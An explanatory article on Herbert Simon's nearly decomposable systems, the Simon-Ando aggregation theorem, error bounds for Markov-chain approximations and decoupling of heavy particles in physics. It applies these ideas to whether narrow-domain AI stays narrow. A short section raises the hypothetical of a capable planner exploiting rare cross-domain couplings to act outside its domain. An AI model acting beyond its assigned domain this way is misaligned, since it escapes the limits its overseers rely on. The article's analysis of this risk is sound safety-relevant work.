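# Nearly decomposable systems and whether real-world domains have natural boundaries

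## What is a nearly decomposable system, and what has it to do with AI?

A nearly decomposable system is made of parts that interact only weakly with one another, while the components within each part interact strongly. The best-known statement of the idea is *The Architecture of Complexity*, by Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who worked on economics, psychology, organisations and early artificial intelligence. He gave it as a lecture to the American Philosophical Society in April 1962, and the society published it that December. Simon used "complex system" to mean, roughly, a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way, so that someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction still cannot easily work out how the whole behaves. He claimed that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature and society, and that near-decomposability makes them far easier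 for people to understand. The ecologist Simon Levin, in *The Architect of Complexity*, credits the paper with bringing together four core concepts: complexity, hierarchy, modularity and near-decomposability.

Simon's main example is a building whose outside walls insulate perfectly. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions that hardly insulate at all divide each room into cubicles. At the start, temperatures vary widely, both from cubicle to cubicle and from room to room. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, though one room may still be much warmer than another. Several days later, the temperature is almost the same throughout the building.

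Simon described the heat flow in this example with a table of numbers. For every pair of cubicles i and j, the entry r_ij is the rate at which heat flows from i to j per degree of difference between them. It is zero if the two cubicles share no wall, large if they share a thin partition, and small but not zero if the wall of a room stands between them. His drawing has eight cubicles in three rooms, so the table has 64 entries. If the cubicles are listed room by room, all the large numbers fall into three square blocks along the diagonal. The blocks hold 22 entries, and the other 42 are either zero or very small. Simon used the letter ε (epsilon) for the upper limit on those small numbers. The influence of one part of a system on another is called coupling, so ε is the upper limit on the coupling between parts. If ε were zero, the system would be fully decomposable, and the building could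 be treated as three independent heat problems.

Simon drew two propositions from this structure. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each part depends on the others only through aggregates, which are single quantities, such as averages, that summarize the state of a whole part. In the first few hours, each room settles at about the average of its own cubicles' starting temperatures, largely regardless of what happens next door. Over the following days heat seeps from room to room, but by then it no longer matters which cubicle began hot, so three thermometers, one per room, are enough to follow the whole building instead of eight. Simon and the economist Albert Ando had worked out the theorem behind this a year earlier, in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961), for systems in which the couplings between parts shrink towards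 zero.

Both propositions depend on time-scale separation, the gap between the fast changes inside parts and the slow changes between them. The rooms still affect one another, but slowly. After enough days, the temperature of any room depends on how much heat the whole building held at the start, entirely because of the weak couplings between rooms.

### Parts within parts

Simon called this kind of structure a hierarchy. He meant a system made of subsystems, which have subsystems of their own, and so on down to some lowest level that the investigator chooses to treat as elementary. Unlike a hierarchy in the ordinary sense, it doesn't need anyone in charge. For example, cells form tissues and tissues form organs, and words form phrases, sentences and chapters. Simon remarked that even in a company, the tidy chain of command exists only on paper, and the real organisation has many other connections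 between its parts.

A boundary in Simon's sense lies wherever interaction weakens, so the parts of a system need not be separate places. In physics and biology, things that interact strongly are usually close together, and we can pick out the parts of a cell by looking. In society, we have to find out who interacts with whom. Nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong and very specific interactions over long distances, so the more a system relies on such channels, the less we can learn about its structure from a map.

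Simon first wrote that at least some kinds of hierarchic systems can be approximated as nearly decomposable. In his summary a few pages later, he made the much stronger claim that hierarchies have this property. The stronger claim is partly true by definition, because anyone who finds groups by looking for dense interaction will find denser interaction inside the groups than between them. But only measurement can show how much denser it is, and so how small ε is.

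In its most ambitious form, which Simon called the "empty world hypothesis", the idea is that "most things are only weakly connected with most other things", so a tolerable description of reality can leave out nearly all possible interactions. He pointed out that Old Mother Hubbard did not have to list everything her cupboard might have contained to report that it was bare. Similarly, someone studying the relations between two nations does not need to trace the dealings of every citizen of one with every citizen of the other.

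The claim that the world is full of nearly decomposable systems is empirical. Simon made clear that nearly decomposable tables are vanishingly few among all possible tables, and fewer still if ε must be very small. He supported the claim with examples from many fields and a parable about two watchmakers, which gives a reason to expect complex things to grow out of stable parts. In one example, he wrote that a commodity's price depends to a significant extent on the prices and quantities of only a few other commodities, plus a few economy-wide aggregates. But he added that household consumption has strong links to most other sectors, so decomposability needs some adjustment to make room for it. He said that the theories in the paper as a whole might have relevance to other fields, but that "application" would be too strong a word.

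The philosopher Paul Cilliers, who introduced a later reprint of Simon's paper, admired it and agreed that complex systems need hierarchy, but he called the assumption of near-decomposability "a little optimistic". Complex systems also contain connections that cut across the hierarchy, and Simon hoped that these were less important. Cilliers replied that they are nonlinear, meaning that their effects need not be proportional to their causes, and that this makes the effects difficult to predict in any general way. If he is right, a small ε under ordinary conditions does not guarantee a small effect under all conditions.

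### From buildings to AI

Simon was also interested in weak coupling because he spent much of his career studying how creatures with limited minds manage to act sensibly. He held that people search until they find an option that is good enough, rather than the best one, and he called this satisficing. *Models of Environment* (Miłkowski, 2016) stresses that the theory concerns the environment as much as the mind. A planner with limited abilities can do well if the structure of its environment makes its problems easy.

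A safe with ten dials shows how large the effect can be. Each dial has a hundred settings, so a burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time, in about five hundred attempts in all. Simon used the example to show the value of signs of progress, but it also shows how separability helps a planner. The right setting of one dial does not depend on the others, and the clicks let the burglar take advantage of this by searching each dial separately.

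Some proposals for safe AI depend on a similar kind of separation. They rely on systems that are very capable in one domain and plan only inside it. A domain here is a set of tasks together with the part of the world that success at them depends on. The engineer K. Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) for thinking of advanced AI as services rather than as a single agent with goals of its own. In a 2018 talk of the same name, he described existing systems as doing what someone wants in bounded time with bounded resources. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate awareness in machines, argues that narrow systems are easier to explain, monitor and regulate because their scope and performance criteria are constrained. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes a case for specialisation that has little to do with safety.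 It argues that specialised systems are more useful and that researchers should stop treating generality as the goal.

Developers keep an AI system narrow by choosing its training, tools and permissions, and by watching what it does. But developers make mistakes. Simon's hypothesis raises the possibility that the structure of the world also helps keep a system narrow. Suppose that success at designing turbine blades depends on metals, airflow and heat, and hardly at all on anything else. Then a system that plans for better blades has no reason to involve itself in elections or bank accounts, even if nobody has forbidden it, because nothing it could do there would improve the blades.

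One view is that domains are separate enough that a planner with a goal in one gains almost nothing by acting in the others. The opposing view is that domains are weakly coupled only under ordinary behaviour, and that a capable planner will find and use the connections that such behaviour leaves unused.

### Two kinds of boundary

Nobody lives in Simon's building, and an observer just reads the thermometers as the temperatures change. Adding an occupant and a door can show how both sides could accept the same facts about coupling and still disagree.

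Suppose two rooms of equal size, one at 16 degrees and the other at 24, are separated by a wall with a closed door. Each hour, the colder room warms by one hundredth of the temperature difference between them. After three hours it has reached about 16.2 degrees. A forecast that ignored the warmer room would have been 16 degrees, which is off by less than a quarter of a degree. For most purposes that is accurate enough, so the warmer room can be left out.

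Suppose someone in the cold room wants to be warm within three hours and has no heater. If they can act only inside the room, they can only wait for it to reach 16.2 degrees. If they can also open the door, which lets heat through a hundred times faster when open, the room reaches almost exactly 20. The room next door, which the forecaster was right to ignore, is therefore the most useful part of the building to the planner.

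The forecaster relied on a boundary for prediction, a line beyond which one can ignore the details when forecasting ordinary behaviour. The wall is a boundary of this kind, but it is not a boundary for planning, a line beyond which nothing offers a planner a better way to reach its goal. Let V_in be the best result a planner can get by acting only inside its own part of the system, and V_all the best result it can get by acting anywhere. V_all can never be lower than V_in, since a planner that can act anywhere can also use any plan that stays inside. A boundary for planning exists if the two are nearly equal. In the cold room V_in is 16.2 degrees and V_all is 20, a gap of nearly four degrees, though the forecaster's error was only a quarter of a degree.

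Simon's table of coefficients does not show this, because it describes the building with its doors in their current positions, and opening a door changes one of the numbers in the table. A door is an example of a rare coupling, an influence across a boundary that rarely matters in ordinary behaviour but is large under particular conditions. One door would barely change an average taken over a long, well-insulated wall, but it is enough for a planner, which looks for the best way through.

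Boundaries for planning can still exist. If the occupant has a good heater, the door is no longer worth opening, because V_in has risen to equal V_all. The same is true if the room next door is no warmer, or if the occupant is one of Simon's satisficers and is content at 16 degrees. A boundary for planning can also exist without a boundary for prediction. A farmer who wants to forecast the harvest must account for sunshine, but no plan for a better harvest includes a step that acts on the sun. Evidence for one kind of boundary is therefore not by itself evidence for the other.

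Simon made a related distinction between the "world as sensed", which a blueprint describes, and the "world as acted upon", which a recipe describes. He thought that problem solving consists largely of translating between the two. But he drew the line in a different place, grouping differential equations with recipes. That would put the equations of heat flow with recipes too, even though nobody acts on anything in his building example.

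Both kinds of boundary depend on how far ahead one looks. A planner's horizon is how far into the future it counts the results of its actions, and Simon noted the common belief that executives have longer horizons the higher they sit in an organisation. If the door stays shut for ten days instead of three hours, the cold room reaches about 19.97 degrees, practically the temperature it reaches in an afternoon with the door open. A forecaster who ignored the neighbouring room would be wrong by four degrees. An occupant who plans ten days ahead has reason to care how warm the next room is, even if they cannot open the door.

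## For how long can weakly coupled parts be treated separately?

The forecaster who ignored the warm room was nearly right after three hours and four degrees wrong after ten days. Ando and Simon's 1961 theorem covers the time in between, for systems with any number of parts. How long an observer can study the parts separately depends on how weak the coupling is and how much error the observer will accept.

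### A building with four cubicles

In a small example, a building has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. The two cubicles in a room exchange heat at rate 1, so a cubicle one degree colder than its neighbor initially warms at one degree per unit of time. Each cubicle also exchanges heat with its counterpart in the other room, at rate 0.01. A1 and A2 start at 30 and 10 degrees, and B1 and B2 at 60 and 40.

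Each row below lists how strongly the four temperatures affect the rate at which one cubicle warms or cools.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | −1.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **A2** | 1 | −1.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| **B1** | 0.01 | 0 | −1.01 | 1 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | −1.01 |

The large numbers fill two square blocks, one per room. Every entry outside the blocks is 0.01 or zero, so ε is 0.01. Each negative number on the diagonal is the total rate at which one cubicle loses heat to its neighbours.

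Some patterns of temperature keep their shape while heat flows and only shrink. Such a pattern is called an eigenvector of the table, and its eigenvalue gives its rate of growth or decay. This building has four. If all the cubicles are equally warm, nothing changes, so the decay rate is 0. A difference between the rooms, with the cubicles inside each room at the same temperature, decays at rate 0.02. A difference between cubicles decays at rate 2 if it runs the same way in both rooms and at rate 2.02 if it runs in opposite directions.

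Any starting state is a mixture of these four patterns. Here the mixture is an overall average of 35 degrees, a gap that puts each room 15 degrees above or below that average, a gap that puts each cubicle 10 degrees above or below its room's average, and none of the fourth pattern. The temperature of A1 at time t is therefore

35 − 15e^(−0.02t) + 10e^(−2t)

and the formulas for the other three cubicles differ only in their plus and minus signs. If ε were zero, the four decay rates would be 0, 0, 2 and 2. The weak coupling moves each of them by 0.02 at most, and that leaves two slow patterns and two fast ones with a wide gap in between.

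| Time | A1 and A2 | B1 and B2 | Gap between room averages | Error from ignoring room B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.00, 10.00 | 60.00, 40.00 | 30.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 21.65, 18.94 | 51.06, 48.35 | 29.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 20.90, 20.85 | 49.15, 49.10 | 28.3 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 24.95, 24.95 | 45.05, 45.05 | 20.1 | 4.9 |
| 150 | 34.25, 34.25 | 35.75, 35.75 | 1.5 | 14.3 |

By time 3, cubicles in the same room differ by 0.05 degrees, while the rooms are still 28.3 degrees apart. The rooms take until about time 150 to come within 1.5 degrees of each other.

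### The theorem

The general result applies to any system whose next state is its present state multiplied by a fixed matrix, or table of coefficients. *On the Near-Complete-Decomposability of Networks of Queues* (Courtois, 1971) gives the fullest step-by-step account. Courtois, a computer scientist, wanted to predict how programs queue for the processor and memory of a shared computer. His systems are Markov chains, which jump at random among a list of states. Each entry of the matrix is the probability of going from one state to another in a single step.

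Courtois wrote the matrix as Q = Q* + εC, where Q* has nonzero entries only inside the blocks, C contains the adjustments that link the blocks, and ε sets their strength. Time is now discrete, and a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks to λ^t of its original size after t steps, so a pattern that decays slowly has an eigenvalue close to 1.

When ε is zero, nothing leaves a block, and each block has one eigenvalue equal to 1 and others that lie below 1 by some margin. Eigenvalues change continuously with a matrix's entries, so a small enough ε moves them only slightly. One eigenvalue stays at exactly 1, the others that were 1 drop just below it, and the rest stay roughly where they were. A system of N blocks therefore has N slow patterns, counting the one that never decays, and all its other patterns are fast. Simon's building, with eight cubicles in three rooms, has three slow patterns and five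 fast ones.

Ando and Simon then proved that if ε is small enough, the fast patterns are almost the same as those the parts would have with no connection at all, so each part at first behaves as if it were alone. They also proved that the slow patterns keep the proportions inside each part almost fixed at that part's own equilibrium values, so the part can rise or fall only as a whole. Hartfiel (1996), in *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem*, described the same two stages for a Markov chain with two blocks by repeatedly multiplying its matrix by itself. Before long, the rows within each diagonal block become identical, so it no longer matters which state within a part the system started in. Much later, all the rows of the matrix become identical, and it no longer matters which part the system started in either.

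Courtois separated the phases by three times, T1, T2 and T3. Up to T1 the parts settle internally. Between T1 and T2 each part is in its own equilibrium, and the other parts still have a negligible effect on it. Between T2 and T3 the parts move towards equilibrium with one another, each behaving as a unit, and after T3 the entire system is in equilibrium. The proof works because T1 hardly depends on the coupling ε, while T2 and T3 grow without limit as ε shrinks.

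T1, T2 and T3 depend on the chosen standard of closeness. For the four cubicles, one could set T1 at 3, when the cubicles in each room are within 0.05 degrees of each other, and T2 at about 3.5, when ignoring the other room causes an error of one degree. T3 could be 150. The phase in which the rooms have settled but are still independent is then very short, even though heat flows a hundred times faster inside rooms than between them. If ε were 0.001, T1 would still be 3, but T2 would be about 34.5 and T3 about 1,500.

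Shpak, Stadler and colleagues point out in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes* that the period when one can study parts separately differs from the period when one can summarize each part in one number. Before the parts have settled, one can study them separately but needs all their detail. Once they have settled, one can do both for a while. Later, one number per part is still enough, but one can no longer study the parts separately.

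The theorem assumes that the system is linear, meaning that effects are proportional to their causes, as heat flow here is proportional to the temperature difference. It also assumes that the coefficients never change and that nobody chooses actions, since the matrix and the first state determine every later state. Mathematicians have relaxed some of these assumptions. *Time scale modeling for consensus in sparse directed networks with time-varying topologies* (2016) studies networks whose members repeatedly adjust towards their neighbours' values. It proves that, under certain conditions, the split between fast disagreement inside clusters and slow movement of whole clusters survives when the links change over time. Nonlinear systems and active controllers raise harder problems.

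### Tolerance, coupling and horizon

A forecaster who treats room A as isolated will predict a constant average temperature of 20 degrees. The true average is 35 − 15e^(−0.02t), so the error is 15(1 − e^(−0.02t)). The error reaches one degree at about time 3.5 and five degrees at about time 20, and it approaches 15 degrees.

While the error is small, a simpler formula does almost as well. Write D for the initial gap between the two room averages, here 30 degrees. Room A drifts at a rate of about εD, or 0.3 degrees per unit of time. If the forecaster tolerates an error of τ (tau) degrees, the usable horizon is roughly

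τ / (εD)

which gives 3.3 for a tolerance of one degree. So there is no single length of time for which weakly coupled parts count as separate. A forecaster who tolerates only a tenth of a degree has until about time 0.33, when A1 and A2 are still ten degrees apart, and so has to reckon with the other room long before the cubicles have evened out. The gap D matters just as much as ε. If room B contained a furnace and started 1,000 degrees hotter than room A, the one-degree horizon would shrink to about 0.1. If the rooms started within two degrees of each other, ignoring room B would never cost more than one degree, however long the forecast.

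Ando and Simon offered the theorem as a justification for partial equilibrium, the analysis of one market with all other markets held fixed. A year later, the economists Fisher and Ando (1962) presented it to political scientists in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems* as an answer to a general worry about the phrase "other things being equal". Anyone who studies one country's economy, or one group's behaviour, takes some outside variables as given and assumes that others have no effect. Usually neither assumption is exactly true. Fisher and Ando stated that in such cases the theorem guarantees that, for any standard of approximation short of exactness, some nonzero degree of coupling is weak enough to meet it.

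The scholar picks the tolerance first, and the theorem then guarantees that a small enough ε exists, but the ε of an actual economy or group may not be that small. For the four cubicles, keeping the error at time 100 to one degree would require an ε of about 0.00035, and keeping it to a tenth of a degree would require an ε ten times smaller. The building's walls leak about thirty times too much for even the one-degree tolerance.

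Fisher and Ando's second theorem extends the result to systems in which influence is strong in one direction and weak in the other. In one of their examples, the countries in one arms race may respond strongly to the weapons stocks in a second race but have almost no effect on it. In the short run, an analyst can ignore this weak feedback but must still take the second race's stocks into account when studying the first. In the long run, the feedback matters too, but only through aggregates. The farmer and the sun are an extreme case, because the farmer has no effect on the sun.

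Another of their examples concerns voters who drift between political parties. Fisher and Ando used "cohesiveness" for how well a set of parties keeps its voters. If we work out the share of each party's voters who stay within the set, cohesiveness lies between the lowest and highest of those shares. Courtois used the same measure for computers, where it is the long-run probability that a system that has stayed in one part so far will stay there for one more step. A matrix is nearly decomposable into given parts if every part's cohesiveness is close enough to 1.

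All this establishes that a small enough ε exists, but not how large the error is for a given ε. In *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, Courtois (1975) found that the accuracy of the approximation depends on the maximum coupling between parts and on two properties of the parts. The first is their conditioning, roughly how little their solutions change when their entries change slightly. The second is their indecomposability, or how far each part is from splitting into two weakly linked pieces. Two systems with the same ε can therefore have very different errors.

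For a given system, the error of his method shrinks in proportion to ε, so halving the coupling roughly halves the error. Courtois also gave a procedure for estimates of order ε², and Truffet noted that others had since reached higher orders (*Near Complete Decomposability*). Engineers still rely on this theory. Kalantzis, Squillante and Wu developed faster ways to compute the long-run behaviour of such systems (*On Mixed-Precision Iterative Methods and Analysis for Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Processes*, 2025). They described these methods as broadly useful for designing and optimising computer systems.

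### What a planner has to know about the outside

The theorem is about forecasts, which planners need, and how far ahead they plan determines how much of the outside those forecasts must include. Someone in room A who plans two units of time ahead and can tolerate an error of one degree can leave room B out of the model. Someone who plans 150 units ahead cannot, because a model of room A alone would by then be off by more than 14 degrees.

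The better model is only slightly bigger, though. If the planner replaces B1 and B2 with a single block at their average temperature, 50 degrees, and lets that block exchange heat with room A, the forecasts for A1 and A2 are never wrong by more than 0.02 degrees. In this example, room B matters a great deal to room A in the long run, but it hardly matters which of B's cubicles was the warm one.

Much the same holds in larger systems. In *Convergence Rates of Distributed Consensus over Cluster Networks*, Dutta, Boker and Doan (2021) studied networks of dense clusters with few links between them, in which each node keeps adjusting its value towards its neighbours' values. They proved that the time to reach agreement depends on a number of nodes that is small relative to the network.

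An aggregate need not be a plain average. Bousquet and Slotine (2015), in *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems*, pointed out that the components of a part influence the rest of the system through the values they settle to. Cubicles in one room settle to the same temperature, so an average can represent them. But departments of a firm might settle at quite different sizes, and a planner would then need to know their proportions to represent the firm with one number.

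Courtois extended the scheme to systems with many levels. The parts on one level stop being independent when the groups on the next level start to settle. A planner can use this to choose how much detail to include. To forecast the next hour, it might need the temperature of every cubicle in its own room. For next week it might need one temperature for each room in the building, and for next year perhaps one for each building in the street. Its model does not have to grow with the forecast horizon, since it can drop fine detail as it adds distant aggregates.

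The same numbers help determine whether a planner gains anything by acting outside its own part. Suppose an occupant of room A wants it warmer and can add heat in either room but cannot change the walls. Heat that would warm room B by one degree raises room A's temperature by only 0.03 degrees at time 3, compared with 0.97 degrees if it is added in room A. Over that horizon, the rooms can be treated separately for planning as well as prediction, unless heat is more than thirty times cheaper in room B. By time 150, adding the heat in room B warms room A by 0.48 degrees, compared with 0.52 if it is added in room A, so heating room B is worthwhile if heat there is at least about a tenth cheaper. The calculation no longer holds if the occupant can open a door, because that changes how quickly heat moves between the rooms.

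Long horizons also make the size of the weak couplings more important. Suppose a system moves at random between two parts and leaves each with probability 0.001 per step. In the long run it spends half its time in each. If the true probability of leaving the first part is 0.002, the system will spend only a third of its time there. An error of 0.001 in one transition probability therefore changes the long-run answer by 17 percentage points, but barely affects a forecast for the next ten steps. Stewart (1990), in *On the Sensitivity of Nearly Uncoupled Markov Chains*, found this sensitivity to be general and warned that such probabilities may be difficult to determine accurately in loosely coupled systems. He added that the resulting changes are not arbitrary. In the two-part example, the division of time between the parts shifts, but the division of time among the states within each part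 hardly changes.

With heat, by contrast, the four cubicles end at 35 degrees for any nonzero ε, because heat flows equally easily in both directions. A planner who misjudges how easily heat passes through the walls will therefore get the final temperature right but not the time it takes to reach it.

### Drift, jumps and parts that do not settle

The error from ignoring weak coupling accumulates over time. Michel and Siegle, in *Markov Chain Aggregation with Error Bounds on Transient Distributions*, bound the error that a simplified model of a Markov chain can add at each step. Sonnentag (2025), in *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain*, explains how such a bound works. From a state of the small model, one can either take a step in the small model and then expand the result to full detail, or expand first and then take the true step. The new error in that step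 is at most the difference between the two results, and the error from earlier steps does not grow. If each step adds at most 0.001, a thousand steps add at most 1.

That is a worst case, and real errors may partly cancel, but no smaller error can be guaranteed in general. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) proves that bounds of this type are tight for behaviour over time, meaning that some systems reach them. They are not tight for the final equilibrium, where the accumulated sum can greatly overstate the error. In the four-cubicle building, the corresponding estimate grows by 0.3 degrees per unit of time. By time 20 it allows for an error of 6 degrees, and the actual error is 4.9. By time 150 it allows for 45 degrees, although the error cannot exceed 15.

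In a system that moves at random, weak coupling may show up as sudden jumps rather than gradual drift. If the chance of leaving a part is at most ε per step, then, as Tifenbach noted, the chance of still being there after s steps is at least (1 − ε)^s. With ε at 0.01, a forecaster who assumes that the system stays in the same part, and who accepts a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, can be sure of only five steps. With ε at 0.001, it is 51. Averaged over many such systems, the error grows smoothly, as it does with heat, but in a single system the forecast is exactly right until the jump and entirely wrong afterwards. *A combinatorial approach to nearly uncoupled Markov chains. I* describes these systems as having long periods of relatively constant behaviour "punctuated by sudden, extreme changes". An observer who has watched only one of the calm periods has little evidence about how large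 the next change will be.

The approximation can also fail because the parts settle too slowly. Suppose the partitions inside the rooms let heat through at rate 0.02 instead of 1, while the walls between the rooms and ε stay the same. Differences between cubicles now decay at rate 0.04, only twice as fast as differences between rooms. When the error from ignoring room B reaches one degree, A1 and A2 are still more than 17 degrees apart. The planner's replacement of room B with its average now causes an error of up to 0.8 degrees, about forty times as large as before. Courtois's condition of indecomposability excludes such cases, since a room with partitions that thick is close to being two rooms.

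Bousquet and Slotine made the requirement exact for a building with two floors of two rooms each. They assumed that the parts are contracting, meaning that two copies of a part with different starting conditions converge exponentially. If they converge at rate β, the parts settle after a time of about log(1/ε)/β, and until then the slow quantities drift by an amount proportional to ε times the time elapsed. With β at 2 and ε at 0.01, as in the four-cubicle building, settling takes about 2.3 units of time. They also derived a critical value of ε, below which the whole is sure to behave approximately as the sum of its parts. This value is proportional to β, so it halves if the parts settle half as fast. A part may keep oscillating, however, provided that its average over a short time settles.

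In some parts, the effects of the starting state never fade, and in some, small differences grow, as they do in weather. Suppose that differences inside a part double with each unit of time. An outside disturbance of 0.01 degrees then grows to an error of one degree after about 6.6 units, and a disturbance a tenth that size takes about 10 units. Cutting the coupling to a tenth made the usable horizon ten times longer in the building with four cubicles, but here it adds only about 3.3 units, and another tenfold cut would add only another 3.3. Weakening the coupling is therefore a poor way to lengthen forecasts for such parts.

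General knowledge of a field is not always enough to tell whether its systems qualify. Shpak and colleagues expected that evolving populations often would, with groups of similar genotypes settling quickly around a local optimum and slowly leaking to other groups. When mutation was rare enough and changed one gene at a time, a wide range of their models did meet the conditions, though some only trivially. The conditions were hard to meet when the models included recombination, which mixes the genes of two parents and can produce offspring genetically far from either parent in a single generation.

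Even in a linear system with fixed coefficients, a smaller coupling does not always mean a smaller error. Engineers who analyse vibrating structures often simplify the equations by dropping the small damping terms that link one mode of vibration to another. *Diagonal Dominance and the Decoupling Approximation in Damped Discrete Linear Systems* shows that, over a finite range, the error from doing this can keep rising as the neglected terms shrink. This does not contradict Ando and Simon's theorem, which applies only when ε is small enough.

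## Does physics show real boundaries between scales?

Physics offers the strongest evidence that some boundaries are real, because physicists can often calculate the error from ignoring what lies beyond them. They do this with effective theories, which leave out fine detail and are accurate down to a stated size. This is equivalent to being accurate up to a stated energy, since probing smaller distances takes higher energies. An engineer who designs a pump uses a theory of water that contains no molecules, and a chemist uses a theory of atoms that contains no quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons.

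In the 1970s the physicist Kenneth Wilson showed why theories can leave out most small-scale detail. Quanta Magazine's *Theory of Fluids Enters the 21st Century* (2026) describes his method as two steps. The physicist starts with the system's symmetries, the changes that make no difference to it, because these determine which terms the theory can contain. The physicist then zooms out and calculates whether each term grows or shrinks. Most shrink nearly to zero, which explained why iron, nickel and cobalt magnetize at the same rate as they cool, although their atoms differ. The temperature at which they magnetize does vary, because it depends on the sizes of the few surviving terms, and those sizes depend on the atoms. The small scale therefore influences the large one through a few numbers, much as one temperature per room could stand for all the cubicles in Simon's building.

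### Heavy particles at low energies

The corresponding result in particle physics is the decoupling theorem, which Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone published in 1975. Suppose a theory contains light particles and one heavy particle of mass M, and physicists study collisions between the light particles at an energy E far below M. These collisions don't have enough energy to create the heavy particle. It still affects them, because calculations in quantum theory must include "virtual" particles, which appear only in the intermediate steps. Appelquist and Carazzone proved that this effect takes only two forms. The heavy particle shifts the constants of the light ones, such as their masses and charges, and it adds terms that shrink as powers of E/M. *Quantum Corrections in the Resonance Chiral Theory* gives the theorem as an equation, which in simplified form is

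full result = result without the heavy particle, using shifted constants + terms that vanish as M grows

The shifted constants cause no trouble in low-energy physics. Physicists measure the electron's charge in a world that contains heavy particles, so the measured value already includes their effect. This is why, as *Indirect CP-Violation in the Neutral Kaon System Beyond Leading Logarithms* points out, physicists could discover quantum electrodynamics, the theory of electrons and light, without knowing the larger theory it belongs to.

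In the building with four cubicles, ε was fixed and the error from ignoring the next room grew with time. Here the coupling depends on the energy of the process. Bonanno and Polonyi, in *Renormalization Group Analysis of the Heavy Field Decoupling in a Scalar Theory*, write its strength as powers of k/M, where k is the energy scale of the process and M is the heavy mass. Halving the energy or doubling the heavy mass therefore weakens the coupling.

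### Fermi's theory of beta decay

Enrico Fermi's theory of beta decay, from the 1930s, shows how large the error is in practice. In beta decay, a neutron turns into a proton and emits an electron and an antineutrino. Fermi treated this as four particles meeting at a single point and used one constant for the strength of the interaction. According to the modern theory, the neutron emits a heavy particle called the W boson, which then turns into the electron and the antineutrino. The W has a mass of 80.4 GeV. A GeV is a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass, and a proton's mass is slightly less than 1 GeV. A particle as heavy as the W acts only over about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, hundreds of times less than the width of a proton, so in low-energy experiments the interaction seems to happen at a point.

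If the W transfers an energy E, the strength of the interaction is proportional to

g² / (M² − E²)

where g measures how strongly the W couples to other particles. Fermi's theory in effect leaves out the E² and uses g²/M². While E is small, the relative error is about (E/M)².

| Energy transferred | Example | Neglected effect, (E/80.4)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0013 GeV | decay of a neutron | 3 parts in ten billion |
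| 0.106 GeV | decay of a muon, a heavier relative of the electron | 2 parts in a million |
| 10 GeV | collision | 1.5 per cent |
| 40 GeV | collision | 25 per cent |
| 80 GeV | collision | 99 per cent |

At 80 GeV the neglected effect is as large as the one Fermi kept. Collisions at that energy can create real W bosons, and the theory stops being useful. Experimenters first produced W bosons in 1983, about fifty years after Fermi's work. Physicists already knew that the theory had to fail somewhere, because at several hundred GeV it gives probabilities greater than one. So they can compute the error in this approximation and know where it breaks down, which Simon could not do for most of his examples.

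Low-energy experiments also reveal very little about the physics beyond the boundary. They measure g²/M² but not g or M separately, so a W that was twice as heavy and coupled twice as strongly would produce almost the same beta decay. To tell the two cases apart, physicists must either reach higher energies or measure the decay of a particle such as the muon to within about a part in a million.

### How high energies still show through

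The philosopher Karen Crowther lists three conditions for the decoupling theorem in *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014). The starting theory must be complete and renormalizable, meaning that a finite number of measured constants can absorb all the infinities that arise in the calculations. The masses must be well separated, and the energy must be small compared with the heavy masses. Appelquist and Carazzone proved the theorem for only one kind of theory, as *The Standard Model as an Effective Field Theory* (2017) notes, so physicists have needed separate proofs for others.

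*Quantum Corrections in the Resonance Chiral Theory* adds that the theory must not have spontaneous symmetry breaking or chiral fermions. The Standard Model, which covers all known particles and every force except gravity, has both. Its Higgs field gives particles their masses by breaking a symmetry, and its weak force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently.

*TASI-2013 Lectures on Flavor Physics* (2015) explains why the symmetry breaking matters. If a particle gets all its mass from the Higgs field, its mass is M = gv, where v is the strength of the field and g is how strongly the particle couples to it. Since v is fixed, a heavier particle must have a larger g. A correction of size g/M, which would shrink as M grows if g stayed the same, therefore stays at 1/v. The top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle, gets its mass this way. Some of its effects on lighter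 particles grow with its mass, and physicists used them to estimate that mass before experimenters found the top quark in 1995.

Fermi's theory does not fit the simplest form of the theorem either. *Indirect CP-Violation in the Neutral Kaon System Beyond Leading Logarithms* describes the weak interaction as a prominent example of non-decoupling, in part because removing the W leaves nonrenormalizable four-particle interactions. The error still scales with powers of E/M, but each further step in accuracy introduces new constants.

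Beta decay as a whole is a low-energy effect of a heavy particle. The strong and electromagnetic forces cannot turn a neutron into a proton, so even a feeble process that can is easy to notice. Physicists use the same reasoning to look for much heavier particles. Grand unified theories, which treat the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces as one, contain particles with masses of around 10¹⁶ GeV that would allow protons to decay, whereas in the Standard Model protons are stable for all practical purposes. In the simplest grand unified theories, a proton's lifetime is proportional to the fourth power of the heavy particles' mass, so doubling that mass makes protons last sixteen times longer.

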